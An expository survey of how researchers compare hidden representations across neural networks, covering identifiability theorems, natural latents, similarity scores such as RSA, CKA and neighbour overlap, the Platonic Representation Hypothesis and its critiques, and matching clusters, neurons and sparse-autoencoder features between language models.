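Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal outputs guarantee nearly equivalent representations. The answer depends on how one measures the difference between the outputs. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability in the first network. Nielsen and colleagues proved that KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the representations are still far from linearly related.

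Their counterexample rearranges clusters. Suppose two networks both give a 99.99% probability that a picture shows a cat, but one assigns most of the remaining 0.01% to "dog" and the other to "truck". The KL divergence between their predictions is tiny, but their hidden layers differ greatly, because the cat cluster lies close to dogs in one network and close to trucks in the other. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks with the same clusters in a different order, then lengthened the output vectors, which makes both networks more confident. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, a similarity score that is 1 when two layers are linearly related, stayed near 0.

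Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, but between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. But the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not close. The comparison therefore illustrates that networks with similar losses can arrange their clusters differently, more than it confirms the theorem. Two units also leave little room for ten clusters, which probably makes such rearrangements more common. On artificial data, they found that wider networks learned more similar representations.

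This counterexample is less of a problem for cluster matching than for the distance correlation. The same pictures fall into the cat cluster in both networks, so counting shared samples would still match the clusters correctly. Only the arrangement of the clusters differs, as in the earlier example of four colours placed along a line in different orders.

A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the networks' logits, the scores that the final step turns into probabilities. Logits for unlikely labels count as much as those for likely ones. If d² is the average squared difference between the two networks' logits, m the number of hidden dimensions and μ the smallest variance of the first network's logits along the m directions they occupy, then the canonical correlation is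 at least

1 − d² / (mμ)

With 50 dimensions, a smallest variance of 1 and a d² of 5, the score must be at least 0.9.

A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no label's probability falls below some minimum, τ. But d² can still be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Cross-entropy training controls the KL divergence, but with a multiplier this large, the theorem gives no useful assurance that good training leads to similar hidden layers in language models.

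The difference also showed up when Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to copy a "teacher". On a simple artificial task, students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but their canonical correlation with it was only 0.58. Students trained on logits had the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.999. In another test, the teacher had learned to recognize bird species and attributes such as crest colour. The KL students did well on species, but a linear classifier reading their hidden layer identified the attributes barely better than chance. So even a network trained to imitate another can lose distinctions the original made if the labels don't depend on them.

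### Earlier layers

Roeder and colleagues' theorem covers only the last hidden layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the approach to earlier layers. They assume that two networks have the same outputs and that the layers after the one being compared roughly preserve distances, changing them by a factor of at most 1 + L. The compared layers must then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). These changes preserve distances, so the result is close to what we need for comparing clusters.

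The assumption is hard to satisfy, since a distortion of 1% makes the square root 0.14 and a distortion of 10% makes it 0.46. Classifiers are especially unlikely to satisfy it, because their later layers are supposed to bring all red samples together, which shrinks the distances between them. In NETtalk's hidden layer, no limit on distortion could hold in the directions that had no effect on the output units. Networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs fit the theorem better, since they have to keep different inputs apart.

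Nelson and colleagues also measured how well separately trained networks align. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the layer's diameter, and the best rotation left 15%. For the last layer of two image classifiers, the figures were 18% and 21%. Errors this large could easily blur finer clusters, though they need not blur widely separated ones.

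### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the environment, whereas the results so far start from a network's outputs. In its setup, two observers, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that the value of her variable follows from that of Bob's, whatever variable he has chosen.

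A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions with respect to X₁ and X₂. It mediates between them, meaning that once its value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. It is also redundant, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk provides no further information about a distant one.

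They prove that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. If Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, then fixing the value of Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's variable can still be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's.

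If Alice's variable is a natural latent, any mediating variable Bob might use therefore determines it. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and either one must determine Alice's. If both observers use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so their values match one to one.

### A mixture of well-separated groups

This theorem applies directly to clusters. Suppose half the objects in a collection belong to group 1 and half to group 2, and each object has two measurements. Both measurements average −3 in group 1 and +3 in group 2. Within each group, the two measurements vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

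The group label mediates exactly, because the two measurements are related only through the group. It is also nearly redundant. Guessing the group from the sign of one measurement gives the wrong answer about once in 740 cases, and seeing one measurement reduces the average uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.0056 bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's approximate version of the theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Any variable that Bob uses to explain the link between the measurements must therefore determine Alice's group label to within about 0.011 bits.

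Bob may use finer groups, for example by splitting group 1 in two. Bob's label would still determine Alice's, but not the other way round. A one-to-one match requires Bob's variable to be redundant as well.

The guarantee requires well-separated groups. If the averages were −1 and +1, one measurement would leave about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the group. The guaranteed limit would then be 1.03 bits, which is more than the label contains, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

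*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay on the meaning of words, tests the idea on a classic dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. A standard program fitted bell-shaped clusters to the flowers twice, from different starting points. By the theory, the uncertainty about one run's cluster labels, given the other's, could be at most 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The actual figure was 0.22 bits, out of about 1.57, so the labels largely matched without anyone having to say which species a cluster stood for. But mediation held exactly only because the program treats measurements as independent within each cluster, which may not be true of real flowers. The calculation also ignored differences between the two runs' predictions.

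Those differences can matter a great deal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers two strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, while Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a tiny probability. About 50 bits of evidence would turn one opinion into the other, which is few compared with a million, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole string and Bob's is empty. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar failure, and the cause is again that KL divergence gives little weight to possibilities that both parties consider unlikely. The essay offers a partial fix, in which the observers construct their latents in a particular way, but the resulting limit on their disagreement becomes looser as the number of variables grows.

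It is also unclear how often the clusters in a network are natural latents. Pale colour chips reflect more light at most wavelengths than dark chips of the same hue, so hue alone does not account for everything two readings have in common. A classifier can get the label right without accounting for the rest.

### Labels, data and content

If someone assigned five labels to the 627 colour chips at random and trained two large networks until they had memorized the labels, the simplified theory of neural collapse would still predict five equidistant points in each network and a distance correlation of 1, because the theory doesn't take into account what the samples are like. This match would come entirely from the labels. The random labels wouldn't change the natural latents, whose definition doesn't involve labels. A match between natural latents comes from the data, once someone has decided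 how to divide the data into parts.

Identifiability falls in between, because it depends on output probabilities. For the memorized chips, these would reflect the arbitrary labels, but a language model's output probabilities mostly reflect which words follow which in real text, so there is more reason to think a match comes from the data.

Even a match that comes from the data may not reveal what the matched states represent. For example, two networks could match perfectly because both track morning light, and the match alone would not show this. Nelson and colleagues distinguish representations that are the same in every training run from those that also correspond to whatever produced the data. To get the second, stronger result, they have to assume that the data come from independent factors through a process that roughly preserves distances.

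The theorems justify some pairings when their assumptions hold, but they don't answer Fodor and Lepore's question of why paired states should have the same content. A natural latent can even be the wrong property. Suppose we have photographs with and without tanks, including tanks at all times of day, and split each photograph into a left and a right half. Each half shows whether it was morning, but a tank may appear in only one. Morning light is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent than the presence of a tank, even if both networks were trained to find tanks.

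## Similarity scores for whole layers of large models

The theorems give conditions under which separate networks should form similar hidden layers. Researchers have mostly tested whether large models do this by calculating one score for each pair of layers, as Laakso and Cottrell did for their colour networks. Most of this work uses three scores, which can give sharply different results for the same two layers.

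### Three scores

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 for comparing brains with models. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, it correlates two lists of distances. But researchers using RSA often define distance as 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of activity, so a pattern and a fainter copy of it count as identical. They also often correlate the ranks of the distances, so stretching the distances doesn't change the score if their order stays the same. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the table of distances shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes.

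RSA gives every pair of samples the same weight. If 1,000 samples form ten equal clusters, about 90% of the pairs contain samples from different clusters, so the arrangement inside each cluster has little influence on the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares inner products instead of distances. First subtract the layer's average activity from the activity for each sample. Then, for each pair of samples i and j, multiply their activities unit by unit and add up the products. If the result is K_ij in the first network and L_ij in the second, then

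CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and rotating or rescaling a layer doesn't change it. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. A direction with a tenth of the variance of another adds only a hundredth as much to Σ K_ij², so CKA can miss fine distinctions almost entirely.

To compute mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the researcher finds the k samples closest to a given sample in each network and counts how many appear in both sets. Dividing by k and averaging over all samples gives a score between 0 and 1. The score depends only on which samples are among the k nearest, not on how far away they are. When k is small, it is the most sensitive of the three scores to local grouping.

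In an invented example, two networks each place four photographs of dogs and four of boats along a line.

| Photographs | Positions in network A | Positions in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| Boats 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20, 21, 23, 24 | 20, 23, 21, 24 |

Both networks place dogs far from boats, but the second and third photographs of each kind swap places between A and B. The nearest neighbour of dog 1 is dog 2 in A and dog 3 in B, and every other photograph's nearest neighbour also changes. The scores are as follows.

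| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 3 | 1 |
| RSA with ranks | 0.86 |
| RSA with straight-line distances | 0.98 |
| CKA | 0.98 |

At k = 3, each photograph's neighbours are the other three of its kind. So neighbour overlap can range from no agreement to perfect agreement, depending on k.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

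Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the idea of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things; photographs and sentences would likewise be two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

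They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with k = 10. Models that did well on more of a separate set of 19 tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and treated the pair as a single sample. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

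The highest score was 0.16, so even the best pair shared on average only 1.6 of each sample's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for the purpose, because it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but they did settle on their measure after another had given a weaker result. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), one puzzle about the hypothesis is that the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

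Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they get larger.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized case. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the inner product of the activities for a and b approaches, up to a constant,

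log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leads each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that neither loses any information. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for captions, so a network trained on either learns the same table of inner products.

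Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and they found that longer captions raised the overlap. They also tested the argument on 20 colours. An arrangement based on which colours appear close together in photographs roughly matched the one in language models, and both resembled human colour perception. Unlike the colour networks in the earlier experiments, which received measurements of light, these language models had learned only from text.

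*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different models share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation for it. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to one.

### Corrections for chance and model size

Larger models might also score higher for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, one related to the width of the layers and one to the number of layers.

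The problem with width is that CKA gives positive scores to unrelated layers, and higher ones when activity varies in more directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score for randomly paired samples as

√(D_A × D_B) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of samples and D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the layers, roughly the number of directions in which activity varies substantially. With 1,024 samples, two layers of effective dimension 20 score 0.02 by chance, and two of effective dimension 200 score 0.20. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(m − 1), which doesn't depend on the layers at all.

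Researchers report the highest score over all pairs of layers, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which picture. They used the same shuffle for every layer, recalculated the highest score, and repeated this many times. If s is the original score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

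They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the earlier set-up. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" revision, in which models converge on which samples are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. This is weaker than the original claim, because agreement on the whole geometry would imply agreement on neighbours.

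With only 12 language models, a correlation of 0.45 leaves it unclear whether any trend remains. Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and a large model's scores 0.50, and chance gives 0.10 for each of these layers. But the large model has another layer, with a high effective dimension, for which chance gives 0.35. The shuffled maximum will usually come from that layer, so the large model's τ is about 0.35. The corrected score is then 0.33 for the small model and 0.23 for the large one, although the large model's best layer would score 0.44 if corrected on its own.

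In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. In comparisons of fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, the correction did not change the trend's direction. The evidence that the overall geometry converges is therefore weaker than it appeared from raw CKA scores, but the shuffling tests have not ruled out convergence.

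### Neighbours and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and compares only which samples are related, while CKA is global and also compares how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. As a global counterpart to neighbour overlap, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the samples with the smallest total length. Two networks score well if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths.

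Tree overlap rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues conclude that models also converge on global relations. However, tree overlap was mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, because every minimum spanning tree links each sample to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these rose with model size.

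You and colleagues also gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed. Under a moderately strict rule, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39. Neighbour overlap then kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. When the rule was ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%, and the trend with capability became flatter. This result doesn't count against matching clusters, since Shea's theory doesn't require distances to agree, but it is a problem for the view that distances determine content.

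### Larger samples

With only 1,024 samples to choose from, the ten nearest may not be very similar to the original. The closest match for a photograph of a car might be some other vehicle, and the closest caption might also describe another vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original pictures and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, of up to 15 million pairs.

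With k = 10, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, but the two models almost never have the same closest samples. In a larger collection, the vision model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. In the same test, the overlap fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models.

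The overlap stayed stable if k was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. Similarly, in a collection of a million pairs, the link with capability vanished at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about one hundredth, so the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian revision is agreement about broad categories. Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of comparison. The example with dogs and boats shows the same effect, scoring 1 for whole groups and 0 for closest pairs.

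Koepke and colleagues also extended the comparison to 55 language models. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the earlier trend, and a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than the newer models' average did. The trend continued in part when capability was measured by commonsense completion or by predicting text. However, the researchers used the same vision models throughout, so a limit in those models could explain some of the levelling off.

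They then used photographs from 1,000 labelled classes, with generated captions of up to several hundred words. They compared the scores with those between two vision models given the same photographs, a more useful ceiling than 1. Between vision and language models, CKA reached 83–92% of this ceiling, but RSA reached only 51–58%. Longer captions raised the scores only up to about 250 words, so missing description can't fully explain why they fell short of the ceiling.

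Koepke and colleagues interpret this as shared coarse structure with different fine structure, but one of their results fits that interpretation less well. When they calculated RSA separately within each class, it reached 77–85% of its ceiling, a larger share than for all the photographs together. Vision and language models may therefore agree on more of the detail within a category than the interpretation implies.

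### Different features, same geometry

None of these corrections can detect when two systems arrange the same samples similarly for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built such systems in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained a standard image classifier on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the categories in one of its layers. They then altered one pixel in every image, at a location that depended on the category, choosing the ten locations so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.9 with the distances between categories in that layer.

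A second network, trained on the altered images, learned to use only the pixel. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was there and did little better than guessing when it wasn't. The first network ignored the pixel, but on the altered images the two networks' RSA score was about as high as that of two normally trained networks. The score was low on images without the pixel, and also for networks trained with pixels in unrelated places.

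This is a controlled version of the camouflaged-tank story. Counting shared samples would probably also be misleading, since both networks group the altered images by category.

A fair objection is that real photographs don't contain pixels placed to imitate another network. Dujmović and colleagues partly answer this with another simulation, in which they placed the pixels by hand, following an ordinary hierarchy of categories. Pixels for living things were near one another and far from those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network resembled recordings from human visual cortex as closely as a network trained on natural images did. With randomly placed pixels, the resemblance was significantly weaker.

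Many real features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats in shape, colour and texture, and resemble ships in none of these. Two systems could therefore get a high similarity score even if one relied on shape and the other on texture. The simulations show that this is possible and make it plausible, but as Dujmović and colleagues say, they don't show that it explains any published result.

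*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the same criticism of the Platonic hypothesis in philosophical terms. Measuring how activity varies across samples cannot show whether a state means "red" or "red or orange", an ambiguity philosophers call the disjunction problem.

### Replies in defence of the measures

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen see it as an advantage that geometry leaves out which neurons carry the patterns, because this makes no difference if a later stage of processing depends only on the distances between patterns. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but object that RSA also discards information about which features of the stimuli produced the distances, which is often what psychologists want to know.

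A holist can go further and argue, following Churchland's 2007 view, that two systems with the same geometry have the same contents by definition, so the pixel network is no counterexample. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the geometry depends on the stimuli, since the two networks' geometries are similar only when the stimuli include the pixel. The holist could then require the geometries to match for every stimulus the systems might receive. This requirement would distinguish the two networks, but no experiment could test it completely.

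The most practical defence is to use RSA to test specific hypotheses. Nili and colleagues describe using a model to predict the table of distances, then comparing it with the table measured in a brain region. A researcher who predicts that the region groups images by brightness, for example, knows which feature the score concerns. Dujmović and colleagues accept this use but criticise comparisons between two complex systems when the features of both are unknown.

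### Controls

Shuffling the pairs shows how high a score could be by chance. It cannot detect the pixel network, because shuffling destroys the agreement due to the pixel along with any other agreement. A stricter test would shuffle samples only within their categories. If the score barely fell, the agreement would come almost entirely from the categories, as it mostly did in Townsend's smaller face networks.

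Two wide layers can resemble each other even with random weights, so only the similarity that training adds is evidence of convergence in learning. Comparing untrained networks shows how much similarity was there from the start. Work on the Platonic hypothesis rarely used this control. Huh and colleagues included one untrained network among their 78 vision models and none in their comparison of vision and language.

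When features coincide, researchers can again separate them by using stimuli that have one without the other, such as the same images without the pixel. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for more RSA studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. To do this, researchers must guess which features might coincide, which is difficult for natural photographs. They can make some progress without guessing by searching for stimuli on which two models make different predictions.

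### From a layer to a cluster

A layer's average score is weak evidence about any one cluster. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 could mean that every sample shares one or two of its ten neighbours, or that 16% of the samples share all ten and the rest share none. In the second case, several clusters might match perfectly. A layer can also score high when its clusters don't match. The networks with dogs and boats had a CKA of 0.98, but if each close pair within a kind were a cluster, such as two photographs of the same breed, none of the clusters would match.

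Researchers can recover some of this information from neighbour overlap, which is calculated for each sample and then averaged. They can take a cluster of 50 samples in one network, set k to 49, and average over only those samples. If the same samples form a well-separated cluster in the other network, the result will be close to 1, even if the rest of the layer is completely different. CKA and RSA are harder to split by cluster because each compares all the samples at once.

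The published averages help in choosing which clusters to compare. Between a vision model and a language model, clusters for broad categories are the most likely to match, while clusters of near-identical photographs or captions are unlikely to. Two vision models, or two language models, share much more of their fine structure, so smaller clusters are worth testing in those pairs.

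## Matching individual clusters and features across large models

Researchers can match clusters in two language models by running the same text through both and counting the members the clusters share. The members are usually occurrences of words, because a language model produces a different point for "bank" each time it appears in a new context. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Fahim Dalvi and colleagues clustered word occurrences in each layer of the language model BERT. Researchers from the same group later used this method to compare models.

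### Counting shared members

Suppose model A has a cluster of 20 fruit names, and model B has a cluster of 40 foods that includes 19 of them. With a threshold of 95%, A's cluster matches B's because 19 of its 20 words are in B's, but B's cluster doesn't match A's because only 19 of its 40 words, or 47.5%, are in A's. A one-way match shows only that A's category falls inside a category of B's, which may be much broader. A researcher should call two clusters counterparts only if they meet the threshold in both directions.

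In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) used a one-way rule with a threshold of 95%. They compared BERT and two similar models, XLM-R and ALBERT, before and after fine-tuning them (training them further) to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They divided each layer's activity into 600 clusters with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters.

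In the embedding layer, which represents each word before the model takes its context into account, 52% of BERT's clusters matched, 46% of XLM-R's and 38% of ALBERT's. The share fell in later layers and was close to zero by the end. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers overlapped. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning cannot change its late layers without also changing the early ones.

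These figures are low for two versions of one model, which should be easy to match. Some of the mismatch may come from the clustering, since a small shift in a few points can change which groups merge first and so change many clusters. One could measure this by clustering a single model twice, leaving out a different tenth of the words each time, and matching the two sets of clusters. If only 60% of those clusters matched, a 52% match between the two versions would be close to the highest one could expect.

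The rule can also match clusters too easily, because it compares lists of words instead of occurrences. Suppose one cluster contains "walk", "run", "swim", "jump", "climb" and "dive" used as nouns, and another contains the same six used as verbs. The lists are identical, so the clusters match perfectly even though they share no occurrences. Counting shared occurrences would avoid this.

Fine-tuning also made clusters match the labels of the new task more closely. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to identify parts of speech, about 84% of its clusters in the final layers matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model. After fine-tuning for sentiment, fewer than 5% matched a part of speech. Two models fine-tuned to identify parts of speech would probably have many matching clusters in their last layers, but, as with neural collapse, the shared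 labels could explain most of the match.

### Matching through human categories

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) covered more models but compared each model's clusters with human categories. The researchers took 25,000 different words from news text, with ten occurrences of each, and grouped their representations into 1,000 clusters in every layer of seven models. The categories included parts of speech, word endings, capitalization and groups of related meanings from the dictionary database WordNet. A cluster counted as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to it.

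| Model | Clusters aligned with a human category |
|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% |
| BERT, with capitals | 47.2% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% |
| BERT, without capitals | 50.4% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% |

The alignment results do not show that at least 43% of the clusters in these models correspond to one another. One model could have a cluster of vehicles and another a cluster of fruits, and both would align perfectly with "noun" although they share no words. Two models could also share a cluster that doesn't align with anything. Many of the unaligned clusters combined several categories, such as one that contained both places and the adjectives for them.

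The high scores of the two multilingual models also reflect grammar less than they seem to. These models split words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters group pieces with the same letters. In XLM-R, a quarter of the clusters aligned with word endings, compared with 1% in the cased version of BERT.

None of these three studies matches clusters between separately trained models. Doing so would require little more than running the models on the same text and applying a two-way matching rule, although clustering takes a lot of memory. Durrani and colleagues report that clustering 250,000 points with 768 dimensions took 400 gigabytes, and current models have far wider layers.

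### The number of clusters

With hierarchical clustering, the researcher has to decide how many clusters to cut the tree into. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters to avoid both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and many clusters with fewer than five different words. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for finding the best number, but neither gave reliable results. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) used 350 clusters, and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400.

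The choice can determine whether clusters match. Suppose two models each have four tight groups of ten words, one each for dogs, cats, cars and boats. Both models place dogs closest to cats and cars closest to boats, but model A leaves a wider gap between the two animal groups, and model B between the two vehicle groups.

| Clusters per model | Model A | Model B | Share of A's clusters matched, two-way | Share of A's clusters matched, one-way |
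|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | animals; vehicles | animals; vehicles | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | dogs; cats; vehicles | animals; cars; boats | 0% | 67% |
| 4 | dogs; cats; cars; boats | dogs; cats; cars; boats | 100% | 100% |

The models are the same in every row. Durrani et al. and Sajjad et al. both report that their results held for other numbers of clusters. That suggests broad trends, such as the fall in overlap from early to late layers, are robust to this choice, but a particular cluster might still have a counterpart with 600 clusters and none with 1,000. A safer method is to compare the trees directly, searching B's tree at every height for the branch that shares the most members with a given branch in A's.

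The number of clusters also affects how much two clusterings agree by chance. If two models each divided 250,000 occurrences into 1,000 equal clusters at random, the clusterings would still appear to share about 2.2 bits of information, out of a maximum of about 10. With 100 clusters, the figure would be about 0.03 out of 6.6. Adjusted mutual information removes this effect. If I is the information that two clusterings share, E the amount expected by chance and H the average information in each clustering, then

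AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses this score to compare clusters with emotion labels, and records how many clusters it takes to bring the score near its maximum. This is a sensible way to study how finely a model separates emotions. It would be a bad way to choose clusters for matching, because the researcher would be picking, in both models, the division that best fits the same list of emotions.

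### Matching neurons in 2015

Clustering assigns each occurrence of a word to exactly one group, but a word can have several relevant properties at once. "Paris" is a noun, a name, a city and something French. Units that can be active in any combination may describe such a word better, and the network's own neurons are the simplest candidates.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had failed to find hidden units with the same function in different versions of NETtalk. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for such matches between deep image classifiers in three ways. The first pairs each neuron with a single neuron in the other network, the second predicts a neuron's activity from a small set of neurons in the other network, and the third matches groups of neurons with groups in the other network.

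One-to-one matching measures the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other on the same images, then chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose neuron A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The method pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, even though A1 correlates most strongly with B1. Every neuron also gets a partner, even a poorly correlated one, so the pairing means little without the correlations.

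According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which applied the same approach to networks that balance a pole, Li and colleagues found that image classifiers reliably learn similar edge detectors, while more semantic representations sometimes differ. Edge detectors are useful for almost any task with photographs, which would explain why they recur. Neurons for things such as dogs or faces, which philosophers would most like to match, recurred less reliably.

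### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers gave up on neurons because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates the activity x of a layer as a sum

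x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one sparse feature, and each z is how active that feature is on the current input. The list of directions, called a dictionary, can contain over 100,000 entries, but only a few of the z values are above zero at a time. Training reduces the error of the approximation. To keep most features inactive, it either adds a penalty on the total activity, known as an L1 penalty, or keeps only the k most active features, known as TopK.

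Fodor and Lepore's objection to comparing coordinates also rules out comparing the directions of features in different models. The usual solution is to run the same text through both models and correlate the z values of each feature in one with those of each feature in the other. Rare features need a lot of text, since a feature active on one token in 10,000 appears only about 100 times in a million. The models may also split words into tokens differently, and then someone has to decide which positions correspond.

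### Different features from the same model

Two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, so it helps to measure this mismatch before comparing two models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activity and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than those with TopK at the same level of sparsity.

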